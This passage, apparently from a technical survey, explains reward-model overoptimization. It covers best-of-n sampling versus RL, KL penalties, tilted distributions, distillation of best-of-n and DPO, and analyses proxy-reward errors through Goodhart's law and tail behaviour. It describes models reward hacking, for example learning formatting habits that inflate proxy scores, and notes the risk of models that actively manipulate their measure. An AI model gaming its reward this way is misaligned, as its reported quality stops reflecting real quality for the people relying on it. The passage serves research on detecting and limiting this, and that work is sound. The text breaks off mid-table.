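One of their examples shows the problem. Asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the 1.2-billion-parameter policy produced "A sponge" as its best-of-10 answer, with a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of potholes and the damage they do to vehicles, and it scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Gold reward can change erratically with n on a single prompt, and the clean curve appears only in averages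 over many prompts.

Nakano and colleagues had faced the same problem a year earlier. They predicted human preferences by scoring the selected answers with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of their data. Its predictions matched people's judgements well up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate human preference at sufficiently large n, because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too. A curve measured this way may therefore peak later than human preference does, or not at all.

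The labels in the original experiment were also less noisy than human labels, because the gold model was free of the disagreement found among human labellers. All the fitted curves come from one family of models and one set of instructions, although the researchers report visually similar results on the WebGPT task.

### An earlier decline in school mathematics

Math problems don't need a synthetic gold reward, because an answer key provides the true one. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had already tested a verifier of 6 billion parameters on GSM8K, their collection of school word problems. The share of problems solved rose as they increased n to 400, then fell. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. For their other experiments they used n = 100, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation.

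They also found that a large n helps more if the program takes a vote among the k highest-ranked solutions and returns the most common final answer, instead of returning the top-ranked solution. Suppose the five highest-ranked solutions to a problem end in 18, 24, 24, 31 and 24, in rank order. Plain best-of-n returns 18, while the vote returns 24. With voting, a wrong solution with an inflated score wins only if other highly ranked solutions share its answer.

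The best k grew more slowly than n. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions and about the top 30 of 3,200, so the voting share fell from 3–5% to about 1%. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, so it works for numbers but not essays. It also fails when the highest-ranked solutions share the same mistake.

### Does the decline appear with newer models?

It does, though not everywhere, and the n at which it starts ranges from 2 to beyond anything tested.

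In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) repeated the founding experiment with open models. They used a pool of 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and a gold reward model trained on human preferences. Their proxies had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs with a quarter of the labels corrupted. In some runs the gold reward rose and then fell as n grew. In others the proxy was so poor that any selection lowered the gold reward, so n = 1 was best.

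Gui and colleagues prove that the true reward, as a function of n, cannot turn more often than the average true reward does as one moves up the proxy reward ranking. If the average true reward rises to a single peak along the ranking and then falls, best-of-n has at most one peak too, so anyone who sees the curve start to fall can stop there. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose the correct answers are those between the 60th and 80th percentiles by proxy reward, plus the top 0.1%. Best-of-n is then right with probability 0.8^n − 0.6^n + 1 − 0.999^n. This is 20% at n = 1, 30% at n = 3, 3% at n = 25 and 63% at n = 1,000, so the curve turns twice.

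Aouad and colleagues updated the experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They focused on the height of the peak, which rose with the amount of preference data. It still rose when they added enough noise to change about a third of the labels, so the original experiment's results probably did not depend on its unrealistically clean labels.

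In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open reward models against the answer key for MATH500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, with n up to 1,024. They fitted the form d(α − βd) to both the proxy reward and the accuracy, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the accuracy curve. This score strongly predicted which reward models would do well in best-of-64. However, it measures how far the curves diverge, which can happen without accuracy falling. Testing one reward model this way took more than 500,000 model runs.

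Fitting this form to accuracy can also suggest a decline that isn't there. With a perfect verifier and a policy that is right 30% of the time, accuracy is 1 − 0.7^n, which never falls. But a curve of the form d(α − βd) through the gains at n = 4 and n = 64 peaks near n = 120, because the form cannot level off. For accuracy, the measured points are a safer guide to any decline than a fitted peak.

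In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used the largest answer pools of any test with answer keys. They took an existing set of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming, and scored them with six highly ranked reward models. As n grew, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the n, rose quickly. Best-of-n accuracy often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell, and the gap between the two often widened. Accuracy fell particularly often with one of the reward models, RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

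Yano and colleagues also show why results at small n may not predict results at large n. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct answer has a better than even chance of outscoring a random wrong one. If that chance is q and the policy is right with probability p, the gain is p(1−p)(2q−1). With p = 30% and q = 75%, accuracy rises from 30% to 40.5%. This gain depends on how typical answers score, whereas accuracy at large n depends on the few answers with the highest scores. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark of pairwise comparisons and still lose accuracy at n = 1,000.

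Gui and colleagues found far fewer declines. They drew 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received the usual input of question and answer, none of the eight accuracy curves had a statistically supported decline up to n = 256. Accuracy did clearly decline on MATH-500 when the researchers withheld the question from one reward model, Tulu-3 8B. It peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not produce a supported decline, so the cause may have been the changed input format rather than the missing question.

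Best-of-n did worse on code. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt. The only supported rise and fall in scores was on a set of short Python programming problems, where the score with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 points by n = 32. Three other reward models lowered scores on the same problems from the second sample onwards, and by n = 32 the scores were 7.6 to 17.1 points below those from taking a single answer. One of these three models had 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent the loss.

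Differences between the experiments may explain why the two 2026 results on answer keys seem to conflict. Yano and colleagues used answer pools about 40 times as large as Gui and colleagues' largest, drew many answers from older models, and included settings with visible declines without requiring each one to pass a significance test. The decline Cobbe and colleagues found began at n = 400, so a test ending at n = 256 would have missed it too. It is reasonable to conclude that performance with current reward models usually doesn't decline within a few hundred samples on standard mathematics, and that code needs checking even at n = 2. All of these answer pools come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the values of n may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

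There is less evidence outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and instructions. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured candidate actions whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers tested remedies for this at n = 75.

An accuracy curve that rises up to the full pool size can still flatten or fall at larger n. Suppose a reward model works well except on the 0.1% of answers it scores highest, where it ranks wrong answers first. Gui and colleagues' bound implies that this fault can change accuracy by at most 3.2 points at n = 32, because best-of-32 returns an answer from that group only 3.2% of the time. The limit rises to 23 points at n = 256 and 63 points at n = 1,000. An engineer who plans to deploy best-of-1,000 therefore needs to test it on pools of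 at least 1,000 answers.

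## Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can optimize against the same reward model. Best-of-n only uses the scores to choose among finished answers, whereas reinforcement learning uses them to change the model. A training program samples answers, scores them, adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats this with the updated model. The trained model then needs only one sample per request, whereas best-of-n needs n.

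For this reason *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classes best-of-n as a way to use more compute at inference rather than as a rival training method. It still supports comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning for some purposes, because researchers can measure the KL divergence from the reference policy for both. For a trained model, they average the log ratio of the model's probability to the reference policy's over the model's own answers.

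### The reinforcement learning curve

Gao and colleagues also optimized their proxy reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The gold reward again rose and then fell, but along a different curve:

gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence, but α and β have their own values for reinforcement learning. Dividing the formula by d gives a straight line in ln d, so linear regression works here too. The formula is probably wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The researchers acknowledge this and report that the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

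The slope of the curve is α − β ln d − β. It is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the bracket α − β ln d equals β, so the gold reward is βd. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.7 times the value of d at the peak.

With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4, or 55 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.48 standard deviations. If β is 0.3, the peak moves in to 7.4 nats and its gold reward drops to 0.82. In the experiment, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, and β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore move the peak much further out.

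The next table compares the shapes of the two curves. It gives distance as a multiple of each method's peak distance, and gold reward as a share of the method's peak gold reward.

| Distance d, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 3 | −3.00 | −0.30 |

Past its peak, the best-of-n curve falls much more steeply than the reinforcement learning curve. But few people will reach the steep part in practice, because n grows exponentially with KL. A training run doesn't have this constraint and can pass its peak simply by continuing.

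Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate what happens if developers stop k times to collect fresh human comparisons and train a new reward model. If each round covers a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the rounds add up to d(α − β ln d + β ln k), a gain of βd ln k over a single run. They did not test this estimate, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

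### Comparing by KL and by proxy reward

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-n, measured by KL divergence, to achieve the same gain in gold reward. It also reached a much higher KL before overoptimization set in. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with ln n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

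The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Early in training, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, so it needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward. It then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

The difference in KL arises partly because best-of-n changes an answer's probability only according to its rank, so two answers with nearly equal scores keep nearly the same relative frequency. Training can change that relative frequency by any amount. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in a thousand with a certain phrase, and the trained model always does. This alone adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, more than the total divergence of best-of-1,000, even if the phrase has no effect on the score.

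KL divergence therefore can't rank methods by how strongly they optimize. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that it can't rank them by risk either. A method may move far from the reference policy in directions where the scorer is accurate, while a small shift can concentrate probability on an error close to that policy.

The right axis depends on the question. KL is suitable for comparing reward models under a single method, where Gao and colleagues found clean trends with it, and for measuring how far the outputs have moved. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward, with the same reward model for both methods, shows how much of a rise in score is real under each. For someone choosing a method to deploy, the best true reward each method reaches and the compute it needs for training and for each request matter more than either axis.

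### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers commonly subtract a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the reward during training. Gao and colleagues set λ to zero in their main runs and varied it in a separate experiment. At a given KL, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty, but the proxy reward was higher with a penalty, which widened the gap between the two. The penalty also made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done.

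They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO also keeps each update close to the most recent policy, which indirectly slows the drift away from the reference policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why. One setup is not enough evidence to conclude that KL penalties never do better than early stopping.

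### Comparisons on newer models

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. They trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of similar size, in all four pairings, for 600 steps with a KL penalty. The gold reward was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models. For best-of-n, they drew 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

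Gold reward did not fall with best-of-n sampling up to n = 256. Under reinforcement learning, proxy reward kept rising while gold reward levelled off. The comparison uses the unbacked share of the proxy gain, which is 1 minus the gold gain divided by the proxy gain. A share of zero means gold reward rose as much as proxy reward, and a negative share means it rose more.

| Policy and reward model | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at step 600 |
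|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward model | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward model | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward model | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama policy, Llama reward model | 34% | 17% | 66% |

At 4 nats, reinforcement learning had a lower unbacked share than best-of-n in three of the four pairings. In the fourth, the 95% interval for reinforcement learning (35% to 56%) included the best-of-n figure. Gao and colleagues saw a larger early gap, but they compared the methods at equal proxy reward and trained without a penalty.

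The large unbacked shares appeared much later in training. By step 600, the policies had moved 112 to 261 nats from where they started, and best-of-n would need an n of about 10^49 to reach even 112 nats. Some of the unbacked gain also came from formatting habits learned in training. When the researchers stripped the formatting from the answers of the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, 35% of the unbacked gain disappeared. Under best-of-n, formatting accounted for none of the unbacked gain.

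The gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak in the main runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. The reward fell by 0.067 in an exploratory run with a penalty one-fifth as strong, and by 0.007 or less in runs with stronger penalties. These results are consistent with the penalty limiting the fall, but they come from only a few runs with small models.

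Despite these differences, best-of-n can help developers choose a reward model for training. In mathematics, the overoptimization score that Kim and colleagues calculated from best-of-n accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how well policies did after PPO training against the same reward models. Reward models that did well under best-of-n also tended to do well under PPO, at least on that task.

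The two methods can also be combined by sampling n answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, but the gains don't simply add up. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that training with verifiable rewards, such as whether code passes its tests, lowered the quality of best-of-n at large n. Training for the best result among several samples, instead of the average, worked as a remedy on coding tasks.

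### The policy that a KL penalty favours

With a penalty of λ per nat, there is an exact formula for the policy that maximizes average reward minus penalty. It is called the exponentially tilted distribution:

tilted probability = reference probability × e^(reward/λ) / Z

Z is the average of e^(reward/λ) over the reference policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small λ concentrates probability on the answers with the highest rewards, and a large λ leaves the reference policy almost unchanged.

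*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Take the logarithm of the formula to express the reward in terms of the tilted probability, then substitute this into the objective. For any policy, the result is

average reward − λ × KL from the reference policy = λ ln Z − λ × KL from the tilted distribution

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when the policy is the tilted distribution, so that distribution is the unique optimum. A policy whose KL divergence from it is one nat has an objective value exactly λ below the maximum.

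Tilting can be similar to best-of-n, as the four answers about the Moon show. Suppose the model gives only these answers, each a quarter of the time. Then best-of-2 and tilting with λ ≈ 1.31 both have a KL divergence of 0.17 nats.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Best-of-2 | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.6 | 25% | 6% | 8% |
| Vague | 0.3 | 25% | 19% | 16% |
| Plain | 1.1 | 25% | 31% | 29% |
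| Long | 1.7 | 25% | 44% | 47% |

The average proxy reward is 0.625 for the reference policy, 1.106 for best-of-2 and 1.114 for the tilted distribution, so best-of-2 achieves 98% of the possible gain at that divergence.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution as answers get longer, provided that n grows exponentially with length. They assumed that tokens are independent of each other and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which is true of real language models. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with rewards that are still sums of local terms. They proved only that the divergence per token goes to zero, so the total divergence over a long answer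 could still be large.

They also found that, for a single draw without ties, the two distributions coincide if and only if the reward is a constant plus a positive multiple of ln u, where u is the answer's quantile. As derived earlier, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). Because u^(n−1) = e^((n−1) ln u), this is an exponential tilt with ln u as the reward and λ = 1/(n−1).

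Best-of-n is always the exact optimum for a reward of ln u, where u is the answer's score percentile written as a fraction, even when it isn't the optimum for the score itself. This reward is about −4.6 for an answer at the 1st percentile, −0.7 at the median and −0.01 at the 99th, so it penalizes bad answers heavily and barely distinguishes good answers from excellent ones. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that best-of-n gives essentially the highest possible win rate for a given KL divergence.

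Best-of-n can fall well short of the optimum when the size of the reward matters and not just the ranking. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, which have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns the middle answer half the time and the best one 19% of the time. A tilted distribution with the same KL divergence returns the best answer 34% of the time and raises the average reward by about 0.23, compared with 0.15 for best-of-4. In this example, best-of-n approaches the optimum only when n is around 50.

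All these results concern the reward used for selection. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that how well best-of-n works depends critically on the quality of the proxy reward.

Aouad and colleagues compared the two rules on gold reward. They weighted each answer in the same pools of 8,192 by its exponentiated proxy reward and calculated the average gold reward exactly. The peak gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, as it had for best-of-n, and the fits were almost equally good. Because no model was trained, the test supports a similarity between best-of-n and the ideal result of KL-penalized training, but not between best-of-n and actual training.

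The tilted distribution has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence, and best-of-n is often close behind. Yang and colleagues note that trained policies frequently do worse than best-of-n at equal KL. Because the tilted distribution can't do worse than best-of-n at equal KL, those training runs must have ended some way from it.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

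Since best-of-n gives good results with little KL divergence but takes a lot of compute to run, several groups have trained models to reproduce its output distribution in a single draw. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on the samples that best-of-n selects, as the developers of Llama 2 did. *BOND*, by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), presents a more elaborate method.

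Their method relies on the fact that best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 policy is best-of-4 of the original. After ten such rounds the target is best-of-1,024, although no step ever compares more than two answers from the policy it imitates. That policy, called the anchor, starts as the reference policy and slowly follows the model in training. The practical version repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt, draw one answer from the model in training and two from the anchor, and score all three.
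2. Raise the model's probability of giving the better of the two anchor answers. This is ordinary imitation, which teaches the model to cover everything that best-of-2 might return.
3. Give the model's own answer a reward of −ln 16 ≈ −2.8 if it scores below both anchor answers, and zero otherwise. Subtract the log ratio between the model and the anchor, and use the result for a reinforcement learning update. This concentrates the model on answers that best-of-2 favours.
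4. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction of the way towards the model's, 2% in the main experiment.

The value −ln 16 calibrates the average reward to equal ln u at the median, where u = 0.5. A median answer loses to both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(ln 16)/4 = −ln 2 = ln 0.5.

Sessa and colleagues combined steps 2 and 3 with equal weight. In a summarization test, the combination matched the best-of-n distribution better than imitation or reinforcement learning alone. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method achieved more reward for a given KL than REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, did at any of four penalty strengths. However, the reward in this comparison is the same one that the training maximized, so the result doesn't establish that imitation causes less overoptimization. Google DeepMind used the method for several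 released models, including Gemma 1.1.

At inference, a model trained to imitate best-of-64 generates one answer per request instead of 64, and that answer doesn't need to be scored. But training also requires generating answers. With 128 prompts per step and three answers per prompt, an illustrative run of 5,000 steps generates 1.92 million. At 63 fewer answers per request, the model saves that many after about 30,000 requests, leaving aside the compute used to update the weights.

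Imitation also loses best-of-n's guaranteed limit on how often a rare kind of harmful answer can appear. Changing the reward model requires retraining. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually causes overoptimization, and the repeated version of their method has no fixed n at which it stops, so someone has to track the true reward during the run and decide when to end it.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

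The tilted distribution is also the basis of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as λ times the log ratio between the tilted and reference policies, plus λ ln Z. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The resulting loss depends only on the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy assign to the answers.

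In 2024 Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct alignment overoptimizes too. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven KL penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. As KL increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

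The reinforcement learning form d(α − β ln d) fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, so the curves alone don't show whether direct preference training overoptimizes more like reinforcement learning or more like best-of-n.

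## Diagnosing why true quality falls

Suppose best-of-n raises the average proxy reward by 3 points but the true reward by only 1. A measurement at a single n can't show why. The scores may just be noisy, in which case more samples will still help a little, or selection may have started to find answers that the scorer badly overrates, in which case more samples will lower the true reward.

### Noise shrinks the gain but never reverses it

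Take the simplest kind of imperfect scorer. Each answer's proxy reward is its true reward X plus an error Z, and the error is independent of X. If both are Gaussian, then for each extra point of proxy reward, the true reward rises on average by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues prove that a high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better, because luck accounts for the other half. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

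The next table gives the gains from best-of-n when X and Z both have a standard deviation of 1.

| n | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 60,000 | 6.04 | 3.02 |

If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real at every n. More noise lowers this fraction but can't make it negative, so true quality never falls. Even when the error has nine times the variance of the quality, a tenth of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues did see a fall in gold reward, their measure of true quality, so they concluded that something other than this kind of noise was contributing.

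### One overrated answer in a thousand

With a rare fault added, one answer in 1,000 gets the highest possible proxy reward but has a true reward of 0. The other answers have an average true reward of 3, with the same equal-variance noise as before. Best-of-n returns a faulty answer whenever the n draws include at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n.

| n | Chance of returning a worthless answer | True reward without the fault | True reward with the fault |
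|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.09 | 4.05 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 4.66 | 4.37 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.77 | 4.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.29 | 1.95 |

The true reward peaks near n = 60, and by n = 1,000 it is well below that of a single answer. The fault is almost invisible up to n = 10. It would also be hard to find in an ordinary test of the reward model, because 1,000 random pairs of answers would contain only about two of the worthless answers.

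Khalaf and colleagues deliberately created this kind of fault. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward, except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. As n grew, the true reward rose and then fell.

### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people target it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with distinguishing four mechanisms behind it.

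Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the proxy. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets some benefit, but less than you would expect from their heights, because height is only partly related to skill.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches unusual cases where the normal relationship between reward and true quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contain only answers that improve with length. The model learns that longer is always better, and selection then picks answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They expect this effect to account for most of the decline in their curves and most of the coefficient β.

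Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be longer, but choosing a longer answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look like the noise effect in a plot of true reward against proxy reward.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a system that actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their fitted curves might fail for models that can.

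### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can also cause a decline if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are common enough that the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Financial returns are a well-known heavy-tailed example, while Gaussian errors are light-tailed.

Suppose an answer scores 20 points above average, and quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 point. The answer could be average with a scoring error of 20, or excellent (3 standard deviations above average) with an error of 17. Excellent answers are about 90 times rarer than average ones. If the density of an error of size z falls as 1/z⁴, an error of 17 is only 1.9 times as likely as an error of 20, so the answer is probably average. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 17 is about 10^24 times as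 likely as an error of 20, so the answer is far more likely to be excellent than average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turned this reasoning into theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They keep only answers that score above a threshold and raise the threshold without limit, which is similar to best-of-n with ever larger n. They assume that error and quality are independent.

- If the error has a heavy tail, and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of the remaining answers returns to that of the reference policy. All the benefit of selection disappears.
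- If the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential, as a Gaussian's does, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

Gui and colleagues worked out the intermediate case, where the error has an exponential tail and the true reward is bounded, and found that the true reward levels off as n grows. For example, let correct answers be worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and let the error follow a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale 1. If 30% of the reference policy's answers are correct, accuracy rises towards a limit of 54%.

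Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward may not lower the true reward at practical values of n. In simulations up to n = 512, Gui and colleagues found that the heaviest-tailed errors made the true reward decline at every level of correlation between proxy and true reward. With a milder heavy-tailed error (a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), the true reward was still rising at n = 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall.

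If the error doesn't depend on quality, best-of-n can't do worse on average than a single sample, however heavy the error's tail. A better answer always has at least as good a chance of being selected as a worse one, so selection never favours bad answers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a related distinction between a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which overoptimizing the measure is useless, and a strong form, in which it is harmful.

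### Why a KL limit fails with heavy tails

Developers often limit the KL divergence from the reference policy to try to reduce the damage from reward errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that this fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, because for any target proxy score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

Suppose a fraction 1/t³ of the reference policy's answers have a proxy reward above t. A new policy behaves the same way, except that 1% of its answers score above 1,000. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10, and the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. If instead one answer in 10,000 scores above 100,000, the average also rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a fraction e^(−t) of answers above t, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats in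 both cases.

Almost all of this policy's answers are ordinary, so if the extreme scores come from error, its true reward is about the same as the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

Best-of-n can't exploit this loophole, because it can't multiply any answer's probability by more than n. In this example, answers that score above 1,000 make up a billionth of the reference policy's output, so best-of-64 returns one at most 64 times in a billion. Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

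Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model were approximately Gaussian. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

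They concluded that the reward models looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. The evidence comes from only two models, both from 2024 or earlier, and a sample of 16,000 gives little information about answers rarer than about 1 in 16,000.

### When the error depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues think that gold reward fell in earlier experiments because the reward models' errors, even if light-tailed, weren't independent of quality. They also allow that a better search might have found heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

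Errors that depend on true quality are the more convincing explanation, because they can cause a decline without being extreme. In Gui and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter Starling model was one of the reward models that lowered scores on short Python problems from the second sample onwards. Independent errors can't push the score below that of a single sample, so the model's errors on code must have depended on whether the program was correct.

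The simplest form of dependence is a correlation between two Gaussians. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the gain in true reward per point of proxy reward at high scores:

(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2 Cov(X, Z))

When the covariance is zero, this equals the earlier ratio. They assume that quality varies more than error, which keeps the ratio positive. If error varies more, a strong negative covariance can make the ratio negative. For example, with variances of 1 for quality and 4 for error, and a covariance of −1.5, true reward falls by 0.25 for each extra point of proxy reward. The relationship is still linear, so true reward falls from the second sample onwards rather than peaking at a larger n.

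A rise followed by a fall requires a different kind of dependence, such as scores that vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Yano and colleagues model the scores of correct and wrong answers as two Gaussians. Suppose correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and half of all answers are correct. Then 69% of the answers that score about 1.8 are correct, but only 39% of those that score above 3.5. As n grows, accuracy first rises because correct answers score higher on average, then falls and eventually approaches zero because the wider spread of wrong answers gives them most of the highest scores.

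They estimate where the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

n ≈ exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

In this example, n is about 7. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers were 1.2 instead of 1.5, n would be about 270,000. The formula gives only the approximate scale of the peak. Across the real reward models tested, correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the wider spread.

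True quality can fall even when the proxy ranks answers well on average. Gui and colleagues simulated proxies with Gaussian errors that were larger for worse answers. In the worst case, the true reward fell 1.94 standard deviations from its peak and ended below that of a random answer. In one simulation where the true reward declined, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a harsher case, where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger for worse answers. Stronger selection then drives quality towards its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail weight alone doesn't determine the damage when error and quality are dependent.

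### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues proved that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. Their theorem applies to any sampling method with one strength setting that meets two conditions. A higher setting must shift probability towards higher scores all along the ranking, and the rate at which an answer's log probability changes with the setting must increase with its score. Best-of-n, where the setting is n, meets both. For example, at score quantile u, the density for n = 8 is 2u⁴ times the density for n = 4, and this ratio rises with u. The log density changes with n at a rate of 1/n + ln u, which also rises with u.

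The average true reward must also turn at most once along the ranking, as the earlier example with two turns showed. The proof omits this condition because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

Under that condition, four shapes are possible. Khalaf and colleagues identify them by whether the true reward is rising or falling at each end of the ranking.

| Shape as n grows | Among the lowest scores | Among the highest scores |
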